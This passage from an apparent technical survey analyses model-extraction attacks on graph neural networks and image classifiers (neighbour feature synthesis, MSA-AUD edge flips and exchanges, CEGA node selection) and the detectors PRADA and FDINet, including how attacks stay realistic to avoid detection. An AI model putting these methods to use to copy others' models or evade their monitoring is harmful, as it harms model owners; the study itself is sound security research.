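- The first sum covers the n known nodes that are one edge away, and the second covers the m known nodes that are two edges away.
- xⱼ and xₖ are the feature vectors of those known nodes.
- Dⱼ and Dₖ are their degrees, meaning how many edges each has, so a node with many connections counts for less.
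- α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the closer nodes.

Suppose an unknown node has two known neighbours. One has two edges and the value 1 for some feature, and the other has four edges and the value 0. A known node two steps away has five edges and the value 1. With α = 0.6, the synthetic value is 0.6 × (1/2 + 0/4)/2 + 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.23.

The formula shrinks features towards zero as well as blending them, because the weights add up to less than 1 whenever the known nodes have more than one edge. If all three known nodes had the value 1, the result would be about 0.31, whereas an ordinary average would give 1. The algorithm printed in the paper divides by the degree twice, which would reduce the result to about 0.11.

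The copier never sends these synthetic features to the target, unlike the other synthetic data in this field. The target labels the known nodes using the true features of the whole graph. The copier then trains the clone on those labels, using the synthetic features to give the clone a similar neighbourhood.

### What the synthetic neighbours add

The method relies on connected nodes being alike, a property called homophily. Papers usually cite others on the same subject, so the words in a paper's known neighbours are a fair guess at the words in the paper itself. Wu and colleagues tested the method on three citation networks, with about a quarter of the nodes known to the copier. Fidelity, in per cent, was:

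| Dataset | No synthetic neighbours | One step away | One and two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.9 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| Citeseer | 81.6 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Pubmed | 87.9 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

Adding the closest unknown nodes raised fidelity by one to three points, and adding those further out lost some of that gain. Accuracy changed by less than one point throughout. Only the gain on Cora is clearly larger than the reported variation. Without synthetic neighbours, results on Citeseer and Pubmed varied by about three points, as much as the gain on Citeseer and more than the gain on Pubmed.

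Real edges mattered much more than synthetic features. On Cora, a network that saw only the features of individual nodes reached 59.0% fidelity, almost 28 points below the clone without synthetic neighbours. Adding the synthetic nodes also adds real edges, so part of their small benefit may come from those edges rather than the features. Giving the unknown nodes all-zero features, or vectors copied from random known nodes, would show how much the formula contributes.

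Changing α shifted the results by no more than about five points in most cases. Larger values worked better on Cora and Citeseer, as expected if closer nodes are more alike, while Pubmed showed no consistent trend.

In a harder version, the copier knows every edge but no features. Wu and colleagues give each node a vector that only identifies it, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The clone's fidelity was 80.9% on Cora, 72.8% on Pubmed and 60.2% on Citeseer. These vectors are neither copied nor realistic, but they let the clone learn from each node's place in the graph. The clone can't classify a new node because the vectors have no position for it.

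Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the same idea against larger models trained on several graphs together with text in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*. Their formula leaves out the division by degree, so it is a true weighted average and gives 0.70 in the example above. They also send the completed graphs to the target, so here the synthetic features are part of the queries. The copier knows the features of 10% of the nodes in four of the graphs and 1% in the largest. Xu and colleagues report high fidelity in all six of their attack scenarios, including this one.

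With so few known nodes, averaging often amounts to copying. Suppose every node has four neighbours, close to the average in Cora, and the copier knows a random 10% of the nodes. Among unknown nodes with at least one known neighbour, about 85% have exactly one, so the one-step part of their average is that neighbour's feature vector. Neighbour synthesis is therefore similar to feature copying despite their different formulas, but it copies from an adjacent node, whose features are more likely to fit.

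### A learned feature synthesiser

Averaging applies the same rule to every graph. Syed, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based Model Extraction Attack on GCN*, train a small neural network, M, to make the prediction instead:

x′ = M(F₁) + α · M(F₂)

F₁ and F₂ are combined features of the known nodes one and two steps away. To train M, the copier takes known nodes whose neighbours are also known, predicts each node's features from its neighbours and reduces the squared difference from the true features. The trained network then predicts the features of the unknown nodes. In principle, it can learn relations that an average can't express, such as a node's tendency to differ from its neighbours in a particular way.

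The abstract gives a fidelity of 85% to 90%, but the main results are lower on two of the three datasets:

| Known nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| 280 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 88.7 |
| 420 | 84.6 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| 560 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
| 700 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 89.1 |

Scores never reach 85% on Citeseer, and on Cora they do so only with 140 nodes. Syed and colleagues don't compare the learned network with plain averaging. With 700 known nodes on Cora, their clone scored 83.7%, while averaging scored 89.6% in Wu and colleagues' experiment with about the same share of known nodes. The two target models differed in size and training, so this doesn't prove that averaging is better, but these results give no evidence that learning the features improves fidelity.

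M may have had very little to learn from. With 140 known nodes, the copier knows about 5% of Cora. If every node had four neighbours and the known nodes were random, only about 27 of the 140 would have at least one known neighbour, and almost certainly none would have all four known. Syed and colleagues describe training on nodes whose neighbours one and two steps away are known. If they mean all of these neighbours, there would be almost no training examples.

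In a separate test with fewer nodes known, only 0.5%, fidelity fell sharply, to 49.9% on Cora, 43.4% on Citeseer and 80.4% on Pubmed. On Cora, which has seven classes, 0.5% is only about 14 nodes. On Pubmed, which has three, it is about 99. The clone had too few labels on Cora however good the synthetic features were, so the drop can't be attributed to M alone.

### When neighbours are unlike

Averaging neighbours' features should fail where edges usually join different kinds of nodes. In a network of buyers and sellers, the known neighbours of an unknown seller are all buyers, so their average describes a buyer. The nodes two steps away are other sellers, so their features would give a better estimate. Using them calls for a low α, whereas a high α worked on Cora and Citeseer.

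The learned network could handle this case if it had enough examples of sellers surrounded by buyers. It should fail when those examples are scarce or unrepresentative, or when the neighbours are consistent with several different values. Minimising squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of those values. If half the sellers with similar customers are 20 years old and half are 60, the best prediction is 40, an age that none of them has. Copying one real seller's record would avoid this, though the record might come from the wrong seller.

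Both synthesis methods were tested on citation networks, where neighbours are usually alike. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from other graphs. It compared 12 extraction attacks on ten graphs and recorded each graph's edge homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs. On RomanEmpire, where homophily is only 0.291, the best attacks using real data reached 77% at a quarter of the full budget.

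Homophily alone doesn't determine the difficulty. AmazonRatings has a fairly low homophily score of 0.452, but the best attacks still reached at least 93%. Its classes are ratings from 1 to 5, so two connected products can belong to different classes and still be similar, as with ratings of 4 and 5. Filling in features depends on whether connected nodes have similar features, which a score based on classes measures only indirectly.

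The AdvMEA attack fell to 21.9% on RomanEmpire. The benchmark paper attributes this to the attack's hidden assumption that neighbours are alike. That explanation is doubtful, because AdvMEA scored only 22.8% with the full budget on Computers, a product network where neighbours usually share a class.

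## Combining uncertainty with diversity

MSA-AD picks its graphs and clusters at random, so the clone may already predict the target's label for many of the new graphs. Zhu and colleagues propose a second method, MSA-AU (authenticity and uncertainty), which uses the clone to find changes to a graph's edges that make the clone less confident about the graph's class. A third method, MSA-AUD, combines the first two.

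On its own, MSA-AU tends to generate the same graphs repeatedly once the clone has settled. Every round starts from the same seeds, so if retraining doesn't alter the clone's ranking of the best changes, the next round produces exactly the same graphs as the last. On COIL-DEL, a full round of duplicates would waste 390 queries.

Zhu and colleagues checked for this by sending the graphs from rounds 19 and 20 to the target and adding up the squared differences between its outputs. For MSA-AU, most of the differences were close to zero. For MSA-AD, they peaked at around 500, and MSA-AUD gave similar results to MSA-AD. Two probability vectors can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so if each value compares two graphs, the researchers must have used the target's raw scores. A copier who gets only hard labels couldn't run this check. The check also doesn't show how often the target's labels changed,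 and the clone learns from those labels.

### Three scores for uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues tried all three of the usual uncertainty measures, adding minus signs where necessary so that a higher score always means more uncertainty. Suppose the clone gives three classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | P(y₂) − P(y₁) | 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06 |
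| Maximum confidence | −P(y₁) | −0.48 |
| Entropy | −Σ P(y) log P(y) | 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.95 |

Here y₁ is the most likely class and y₂ the second most likely. The margin ignores the third class, while entropy uses all the probabilities.

The scores can rank graphs differently. If another graph has probabilities of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, its margin is −0.17, its maximum-confidence score is −0.45 and its entropy is about 1.07. The first graph is more uncertain by margin because its top two classes are almost tied, but the second is more uncertain by the other two scores. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of score made little difference to fidelity.

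### Flipping edges with MSA-AU

MSA-AU changes a graph's edges but never its node features, to avoid contradictions such as the seven-year-old with a long career:

1. Compute the clone's uncertainty about the graph, and the gradient of that uncertainty for every entry in the adjacency matrix.
2. Score each possible change. If adding a missing edge or removing an existing one should raise the uncertainty, its score is the size of the gradient. Otherwise, its score is zero.
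3. Flip the entries with the highest scores, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, up to a set share α of the matrix. The main experiments use α = 0.05, or 5%.
4. After each flip, stop if the uncertainty passes a limit of 0.1, or if a statistic such as the distribution of edges per node has moved by more than 0.05 from the original graph.

For example, suppose four pairs of nodes have these gradients:

| Pair | Edge present? | Gradient of uncertainty | Change | Score |
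|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | −0.30 | Remove | 0.30 |
| 2–3 | Yes | +0.25 | None | 0 |
| 1–3 | No | +0.12 | Add | 0.12 |
| 2–4 | No | −0.08 | None | 0 |

The gradient for 1–2 is negative, so uncertainty falls as this entry rises, and removing the edge should increase uncertainty. If the copier can make only one change, it removes 1–2.

The ranking is only an estimate because the copier computes the gradients once, before the first flip, and each flip can alter the effect of the next. Also, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a flip changes an entry by 1.

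The printed pseudocode reverses the signs in step 2, so it selects the changes that make the clone more confident. The signs would be correct if the gradient measured confidence instead of uncertainty. The experiments probably used a correct version.

In step 4, the pseudocode also takes the uncertainty from the target, although the copier gets only hard labels. As with DiMEx, the entropy of a hard label is always 0 and its margin is always −1, so the limit of 0.1 would never apply. Every check would also use up a query. The copier would have to use the clone for this step too.

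Even with the clone, the limit makes little sense as an absolute value. The margin and maximum-confidence scores are never above zero, so they can't reach 0.1. Entropy is already 0.098 when the clone is 98% sure of one of two classes, so it reaches the limit almost immediately. Zhu and colleagues say the limit should keep the new graph's uncertainty from differing too much from the original's, so 0.1 may be the largest allowed increase. In that case, a graph with a margin of −0.9 would end up at about −0.8, and the clone would still be confident about it.

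The 5% limit on flips also allows more change than 5% of the edges, because it applies to entries in the adjacency matrix. A COIL-DEL graph of average size has about 460 entries, so 23 can be flipped. Each edge takes up two entries, which allows 11 changed edges in a graph that has about 54. Zhu and colleagues found that MSA-AU's fidelity rose almost in proportion to the number of changed edges. This suggests that the other limits did not usually stop the process early, because otherwise raising α would have made little difference.

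### Exchanging first and flipping second

For each seed, MSA-AUD first exchanges a cluster with another seed, as in MSA-AD. It then applies MSA-AU's edge flips and queries the target with the resulting graph. Because the exchange differs every round, the flips start from a new graph each time, even when the clone has barely changed.

The introduction to Zhu and colleagues' paper puts the edge flips before the exchange, but the detailed description and the pseudocode put the exchange first. That order makes more sense because an exchange after the flips could bring in features that make the clone confident again, which would waste the work of choosing the edges.

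### Fidelity on four datasets

Zhu and colleagues trained each target on 80% of a dataset and gave the copier 10% of the data, or 1% for TRIANGLES. They tested three types of graph neural network: the graph convolutional network (GCN); SAGE, which combines a node's own values with a summary of its neighbours'; and GIN, which adds up the neighbours' values to tell more graphs apart. Each clone had the same architecture as its target. Each attack ran for 20 rounds, and the scores are averages over five runs.

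The table gives fidelity for GCN in per cent. JbDA is the graph version of plain Jacobian-based augmentation.

| Method | ENZYMES | COIL-DEL | NCI1 | TRIANGLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 76.0 | 21.1 | 91.1 | 42.5 |
| JbDA | 84.0 | 51.5 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| T-RND | 82.7 | 48.9 | 94.4 | 69.6 |
| Random graphs | 85.0 | 47.1 | 93.5 | 64.7 |
| MSA-AU | 85.4 | 61.6 | 96.6 | 70.0 |
| MSA-AD | 89.0 | 69.1 | 96.3 | 69.3 |
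| MSA-AUD | 89.2 | 72.1 | 96.9 | 71.4 |

MSA-AUD scores highest on all four datasets, and also with SAGE and GIN. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, it beats MSA-AU, which uses only edge flips, by an average of 5.9 points and MSA-AD, which uses only exchanges, by 2.7, so exchanges contribute more than edge flips.

Some of the differences are tiny. On ENZYMES with GCN, MSA-AUD is only 0.2 points ahead of MSA-AD. If the 120 graphs outside the target's training set are the test set, this is about one of the 600 predictions made over five runs. Zhu and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so it's unclear which of the small gains are real. The largest gain over MSA-AD, 9.8 points, is also on ENZYMES, with GIN.

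NCI1 has only two classes, which leaves little room for improvement. With GCN, MSA-AUD raises fidelity over real data alone by only 5.8 points on NCI1, compared with 51 points on COIL-DEL. But it removes about 65% of the disagreements on both datasets, reducing them from 8.9% to 3.1% of test graphs on NCI1 and from 78.9% to 27.9% on COIL-DEL.

Edge flips beat exchanges with two of the three architectures on TRIANGLES, perhaps because flipping an edge can create or destroy a triangle that the target has to count, while a 10% exchange rarely does. How informative a change is probably depends on what the target has learned to detect.

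### What the combination adds

If redundant queries hold MSA-AU back, it should fall behind MSA-AUD only after several rounds, once the clone has begun to stabilize. Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern when they tracked fidelity by number of queries. The two methods were close in the early rounds, and then MSA-AUD pulled ahead.

But diversity may not explain the whole difference. MSA-AD mostly exchanges node features, which MSA-AU never changes, so MSA-AUD also queries the target about feature changes. Using the same exchange for a given seed in every round would keep the new features but remove most of the variety. If fidelity then fell to MSA-AU's level, diversity would be the better explanation.

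The rule for choosing edges seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues combined exchanges with JbDA and T-RND, they found only marginal gains in some cases. MSA-AUD did better at every proportion of exchanged nodes they tried. MSA-AUD was also less sensitive than MSA-AD to that proportion, and less sensitive than MSA-AU to the share of flipped entries, so a copier has less need to tune either setting.

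### When the combination loses

The main experiments assume that the copier knows the target's architecture. Zhu and colleagues relaxed this on COIL-DEL, with these results in per cent:

| Target | Clone | MSA-AU | MSA-AD | MSA-AUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | SAGE | 59.0 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| SAGE | GCN | 30.8 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| SAGE | GIN | 33.6 | 31.1 | 33.4 |
| GCN | GCN | 61.6 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
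| GCN | SAGE | 50.3 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| GCN | GIN | 52.5 | 61.7 | 66.3 |
| GIN | GIN | 58.9 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| GIN | SAGE | 40.9 | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| GIN | GCN | 39.0 | 43.2 | 46.1 |

When the target is SAGE, MSA-AUD scores 2.1 points below MSA-AU with a GCN clone and 0.2 points below it with a GIN clone. Using a GCN clone instead of a SAGE clone lowers MSA-AUD's fidelity by 37 points, much more than the gap between the three methods.

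A copier who doesn't know the architecture could train all three types of clone on the same labels, then compare them on labelled graphs held back from training. The comparison would need no extra queries, and with a SAGE target, a gap of more than 30 points would be easy to spot. But this works only if the right architecture is among the candidates.

MSA-AUD is also not the best method in one of the tests that changed how the network pools its node values. When SAGE sums these values instead of averaging them, MSA-AD reaches 59.7% and MSA-AUD 58.3%. MSA-AUD still scores highest when the other two architectures sum the values, and when any of the three takes the maximum. Including the main experiments, it comes first in 21 of 24 settings.

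### Real data and the number of queries

The comparison with real data makes synthetic queries look better than a fair test might. The copier who uses only real data sends one query per seed, while the other attacks send 21:

| Dataset | Seeds | Queries after 20 rounds | Graphs used to train the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 60 | 1,260 | 480 |
| COIL-DEL | 390 | 8,190 | 3,120 |
| NCI1 | 411 | 8,631 | 3,288 |
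| TRIANGLES | 450 | 9,450 | 36,000 |

On every dataset except TRIANGLES, the copier sends more than two and a half times as many queries as the target had training graphs. This may be realistic for someone who can't obtain more real graphs but can send more queries. It doesn't show that a synthetic graph is as useful as a real one. Zhu and colleagues don't include a clone trained on the target's labels for all 3,120 of COIL-DEL's training graphs, which would give a useful upper limit, like the all-real-images column in the Active Mixup results.

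The seeds-only clone may also have been poorly trained. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many passes through the data they trained each clone for, and Juuti and colleagues more than doubled agreement on MNIST with the seeds alone by choosing better training settings. If the 390-seed clone had too few updates, some of the 51-point gain on COIL-DEL comes from extra training rather than extra information.

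There is also no test of training on synthetic graphs without querying the target for their labels. Exchanging two nodes may often leave the target's label unchanged, so a copier could reuse the seed's label for the new graph. Queries help mainly when the label changes. If a clone trained on reused labels did nearly as well, ordinary data augmentation would explain most of the improvement.

The comparison among synthetic methods is stronger because they all send the same number of graphs, so query budget can't explain the gaps between them. On COIL-DEL with GCN, MSA-AUD beats JbDA by 20.6 points and random graphs by 25.0. Additional queries bring diminishing returns. With SAGE, every synthetic method's fidelity rose by more than 20 points in the first four rounds and levelled off later.

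### Choosing real nodes with CEGA

Some copiers have the opposite problem, with many real samples but few queries, so they need to choose which samples to send instead of making new ones. *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for node classification. The copier knows the features and edges of a pool containing 10% of a graph's nodes, or 25% for a dataset with 70 classes. The budget is at most 20 queries per class.

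CEGA starts with two nodes from each class, which assumes that the copier already knows something about the classes. It then repeats these steps, choosing one node at a time:

1. Rank the unqueried nodes by PageRank, so that well-connected nodes come first.
2. Rank them again by the entropy of the current clone's prediction.
3. Rank them a third time by a diversity score, which compares each node with clusters of the nodes already queried.
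4. Take a weighted average of the three ranks, query the best node and update the clone.

In round t, the weights are:

- PageRank: 0.2 + 0.6e^(−0.3t)
- Uncertainty: 0.2 + 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3t))
- Diversity: 0.2(1 − e^(−t))

These weights are meant to favour the graph's structure while the clone is still weak and uncertainty once it has improved. They are about 0.64, 0.36 and 0.13 in the first round, and 0.23, 0.77 and 0.20 by the tenth. Uncertainty overtakes PageRank in the third round, and a full run has between 90 and 1,260 rounds, so CEGA relies mainly on the clone's uncertainty for all but the first few queries.

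The table shows percentage fidelity at the full budget. The last column gives the estimated fidelity of a clone trained on labels for the entire pool, calculated by adding the reported performance gap to CEGA's score.

| Dataset | Queries | Random choice | CEGA | Without uncertainty | Without diversity | Entire pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 300 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
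| Coauthor-Physics | 100 | 93.2 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 95.7 | 97.7 |
| Amazon-Computer | 200 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 87.1 | 90.7 | 92.5 |
| Amazon-Photo | 160 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Cora-Full | 1,400 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| DBLP | 100 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 65.1 | 78.6 | 88.5 |

CEGA beats random selection by two to five points on every dataset. These gains are more consistent than those from active learning on image models, which were small and sometimes negative. AGE, an older method that also combines structure with uncertainty, scores within about two points of CEGA on every dataset and slightly beats it on Coauthor-CS.

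Choosing nodes well can replace many queries if the task is easy. On Amazon-Photo, querying 160 chosen nodes comes within 0.6 points of querying the whole pool of 765. But on DBLP, querying 100 nodes falls ten points short of querying the full pool of about 1,770.

Removing uncertainty lowers fidelity on every dataset, by more than 13 points on DBLP. On three datasets, the result is worse than random choice. Some of the benefit of uncertainty may therefore come from correcting the other two ranks, which lead to poor node choices without it.

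Removing diversity makes almost no difference, but this is a weak test of diversity. The diversity score is:

0.8 · S(1/(1 + d)) + 0.2 · S(1/(1 + q))

- d is the distance from a node to the nearest cluster centre, in the clone's internal representation.
- q is the number of nodes already queried in that cluster.
- S rescales each part to run from 0 to 1.

The first part, which has four times the weight, favours nodes close to the centre of a cluster of queried nodes, and only the second part favours clusters the copier has rarely queried. The formula therefore mostly favours nodes that resemble earlier queries, although Wang, Lin and colleagues say they set the weight at 0.8 to prioritise under-represented classes. MSA-AD's exchanges produce much more variety, which may be why they matter more.

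### Choosing 100 nodes without the clone

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, leave uncertainty out and choose nodes before sending any queries. Their copier has a large unlabelled graph from the same distribution as the target's training data, and gets hard labels for only 100 nodes, or ten in a harder test:

1. Use an encoder, the part of a graph neural network that turns each node and its surroundings into a vector. For the 100-query test, its weights are random and never change.
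2. Group the vectors into as many clusters as there are queries, using the K-means algorithm.
3. Query the node closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Train a small network to predict the target's labels from the vectors.

MeaeQ chooses sentences in much the same way. An encoder with random weights can work for graphs because it still combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, which gives similar nodes similar vectors. With only 100 labels, the copier may also get better results by training a small network than a complete graph neural network.

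The table shows fidelity, in per cent, with 100 queries and a SAGE target. StealGNN, the method that generates whole graphs, has the same query budget.

| Dataset | Whole clone trained, random nodes | Random encoder, random nodes | Random encoder, chosen nodes | StealGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47.0 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 19.5 |
| CS | 74.5 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 27.1 |
| Physics | 91.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 54.9 |
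| Photo | 83.3 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 24.9 |
| WikiCS | 71.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 40.8 |

Choosing nodes by cluster adds two to six points over choosing them at random. The random encoder helps a lot on Reddit, but on Physics it does worse than training the whole clone. StealGNN's generator has too few labels to learn from, whereas StealGNN's own experiments used 25,000 or more.

In the ten-query test, the target and the clone share one fixed graph, and random encoders work less well. Podhajski and colleagues instead train the encoder on the unlabelled graph, without using the target. On Cora, with different architectures for the target and the clone, training the whole clone only on the labels of ten random nodes gave 39.0% fidelity. Using the trained encoder raised this to 56.3%, and also choosing the nodes by cluster raised it to 69.6%. Cora has seven classes, so ten random nodes will often miss some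 of them.

Podhajski and colleagues also compared K-means with other selection rules. Fidelity on two of the datasets, in per cent, was:

| Selection rule | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Farthest-first | 77.2 | 55.0 |
| Smallest margin | 83.4 | 76.1 |
| Random | 87.8 | 74.5 |
| K-means | 92.7 | 79.2 |

Choosing nodes by entropy does much worse than choosing them at random, yet CEGA loses 5.6 points on the same Physics dataset when it ignores entropy. The results may differ because CEGA starts with two labelled nodes per class and combines entropy with two other ranks. A rule based on entropy alone may pick a group of similar or unusual nodes, especially if it chooses many at once. Podhajski and colleagues don't say how often they retrained the clone for the entropy-only test, so the reason for its low score is unclear.

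Entropy also does far worse than the margin here, although the choice of score hardly mattered for MSA-AU. MSA-AU makes limited changes to real graphs whichever score it uses, whereas a copier choosing from thousands of nodes can pick the most extreme cases, where the scores may differ most.

Farthest-first, which repeatedly picks the node farthest from those already chosen, also performs worse than random choice. It maximises variety but tends to pick outliers, which give little information about ordinary nodes. K-means also spreads the queries out, but picks a typical node from each cluster.

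These selection methods are of little use to a copier with 390 graphs and 8,190 queries, who can query every seed. They could be useful after the exchange step, because COIL-DEL's seeds allow hundreds of millions of exchanges. In every round, a copier could make 20 exchanged graphs from each seed and send only the one on which the clone's prediction is least certain, much as Active Mixup sends one blend per pair. This would select for uncertainty without flipping edges. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show whether MSA-AUD needs the edge flips or just a better way to choose among exchanges.

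## Closeness to real data and detection by the defender

A copier has two reasons to keep synthetic queries close to real data. The clone will be judged on real inputs, so it should learn more of what it needs from realistic queries. The target's owner may also be watching for strange queries. Zhu and colleagues justify authenticity mainly as a way to avoid detection.

Looking real to the defender and being useful for training the clone are separate properties of a query. Krishna and colleagues trained an accurate film-review clone on random words that no reader would mistake for a review. If an attacker sends the same real photograph a hundred times, each query looks real, but the answers after the first add nothing to the clone's training.

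Queries can also look normal individually but suspicious together. A defender who examines each query separately, rather than a client's whole history, will miss this.

### Measuring closeness between graphs

Zhu and colleagues compare each synthetic graph with its original on six statistics. The degree distribution gives the share of nodes with each number of edges. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are also joined to each other, averaged over the nodes, and transitivity measures the same tendency over the whole graph. Cliques are groups of nodes that are all joined to one another. Node connectivity is the number of nodes that would have to go before two others lost contact, averaged over pairs. The sixth statistic is the number of triangles. The table shows the average differences, so lower figures mean a closer match:

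| Method | Degree distribution | Triangles | Clustering coefficient | Transitivity | Cliques | Node connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JbDA | 0.117 | 11.6 | 0.077 | 0.066 | 4.8 | 0.55 |
| T-RND | 0.221 | 160.6 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 44.5 | 2.87 |
| Random graphs | 0.139 | 99.3 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 32.8 | 3.93 |
| MSA-AU | 0.026 | 4.1 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| MSA-AD | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
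| MSA-AUD | 0.023 | 2.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

If these graphs come from COIL-DEL, as the figures suggest, a typical original has about 34 triangles. A T-RND graph would then have nearly six times as many, and a defender could detect it by counting triangles. MSA-AU graphs stay much closer to the originals, partly because the method limits changes to the degree distribution.

MSA-AD's scores are close to zero, but it mostly exchanges node features, which none of the six statistics measures.

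The table also measures closeness to one seed, not to real data in general. A new real graph from the same dataset would score worse than an unmodified copy of the seed, which would score zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much two real graphs differ. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a difference of four triangles is large, or whether the random graphs are unrealistic or merely unrelated to the seeds they were compared with.

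### PRADA's test on distances

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed alongside T-RND, ignores whether any single query looks real. It examines the distances between one client's queries, on the assumption that distances between ordinary inputs roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve):

1. When a query arrives, find the class that the target predicts for it.
2. Measure the distance from the query to each stored query of that class from the same client, and record the smallest. For images, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.
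3. Store the query for later comparisons if its smallest distance is large enough. The cut-off is the mean of the stored queries' smallest distances minus one standard deviation.
4. Once the client has more than 100 recorded distances, drop any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
5. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest. W is close to 1 if they fit a bell curve and lower if they don't. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

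Jacobian-based augmentation fails this test badly. If each step changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, every new image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its parent. The distances therefore cluster at 2.8 instead of forming a bell curve.

The table gives the number of queries each attack made before an alarm. The attacks began with 100 real digits or 430 real traffic signs.

| Target | δ | False alarms | Plain method | T-RND | COLOR |
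|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually detects the attack within a few dozen synthetic queries. Detection would stop the copier from expanding the seed set, but the copier would already have the answers for the seeds. In Juuti and colleagues' own experiments on MNIST, those answers alone were enough for 82.9% agreement.

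To measure false alarms, the researchers simulated honest clients who each sent 6,000 images. Some sent digits or traffic signs from collections other than the target's, and others sent random noise. The researchers counted a false alarm when a block of 50 queries triggered at least one alert.

One honest client imitated a car approaching traffic signs by sending 30 successive photographs of each sign. Photographs of the same sign lie close together and those of different signs lie far apart, so the distances don't form a bell curve. The 0.1% in the last row of the table excludes this client. When it is included, a threshold of 0.94 produces many false alarms, but 0.94 is the only setting in the table that catches T-RND. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not suit every service.

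Storing past queries also takes memory. The queries from an honest client who sent 6,000 traffic sign images took up about 30 megabytes, so a service with 100,000 such clients would need about three terabytes.

### FDINet's feature-distortion index

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, compare queries with the target's training data instead of with each other. They use the values inside the target network, where two pictures of aeroplanes can be close even if few of their pixels match:

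1. For each class, choose the training images that the target classifies most confidently. These anchors number 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other datasets.
2. Pass each query through the target and note the predicted class.
3. At five layers of the network, measure the distance between the query's internal values and those of each anchor in that class. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances, which together form the feature-distortion index.
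4. Feed the distances to a small classifier that labels the query honest or suspicious. The owner trains it beforehand on the target's training images and a separate collection that stands in for attack queries.
5. Raise an alarm if the suspicious share of a batch of queries exceeds a threshold.

The model owner sets the alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average share of suspicious queries in benign batches. For CIFAR-10 and batches of 50, the threshold is 0.47, so a batch must contain at least 24 suspicious queries to trigger an alarm.

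Yao and colleagues tested FDINet and PRADA on batches of 500 queries. The table gives the percentage of batches that raised an alarm, with honest batches in the last column:

| Dataset | Detector | Plain Jacobian | T-RND | Knockoff Nets | Truong and colleagues | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PRADA | 100 | 100 | 28 | 30 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | FDINet | 91 | 93 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | PRADA | 97 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
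| Traffic signs | FDINet | 88 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Faces | PRADA | 100 | 100 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Faces | FDINet | 95 | 96 | 93 | 100 | 0 |
| Skin cancer | PRADA | 98 | 98 | 28 | 23 | 1 |
| Skin cancer | FDINet | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

PRADA catches more of the perturbation attacks than FDINet does, as expected of a test that looks for regular steps. But on CIFAR-10 it also flags 36% of honest batches, a higher rate than for Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends real photographs from another source.

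FDINet needs fewer queries. With batches of 50 queries, it detected 90% to 97% of the perturbation attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 4.1%. PRADA detected nothing at that batch size, but this comparison is unfair because PRADA as published makes no decision before 100 queries.

The Knockoff results probably overstate how well FDINet detects attacks. For three of the four datasets, its classifier was trained on images from the same collection as the attack's queries, although the two sets didn't overlap. The results for perturbed images are more convincing because the classifier wasn't trained on any.

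The honest queries were also easy for the detector to handle because Yao and colleagues drew them from the target's own dataset. A real customer may have a different camera or serve different patients, so their images could lie far from the anchors even when they are not attacking the model. PRADA's evaluation was stricter in this respect because some of its honest clients used other collections.

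Even a low false-alarm rate can harm many customers if copiers are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 clients, ten of them copiers, and a detector catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. It will flag nine or ten copiers and about 100 honest clients, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. The zeros in the table don't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, because the percentages look like counts out of 100 batches, and no alarms in 100 batches is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

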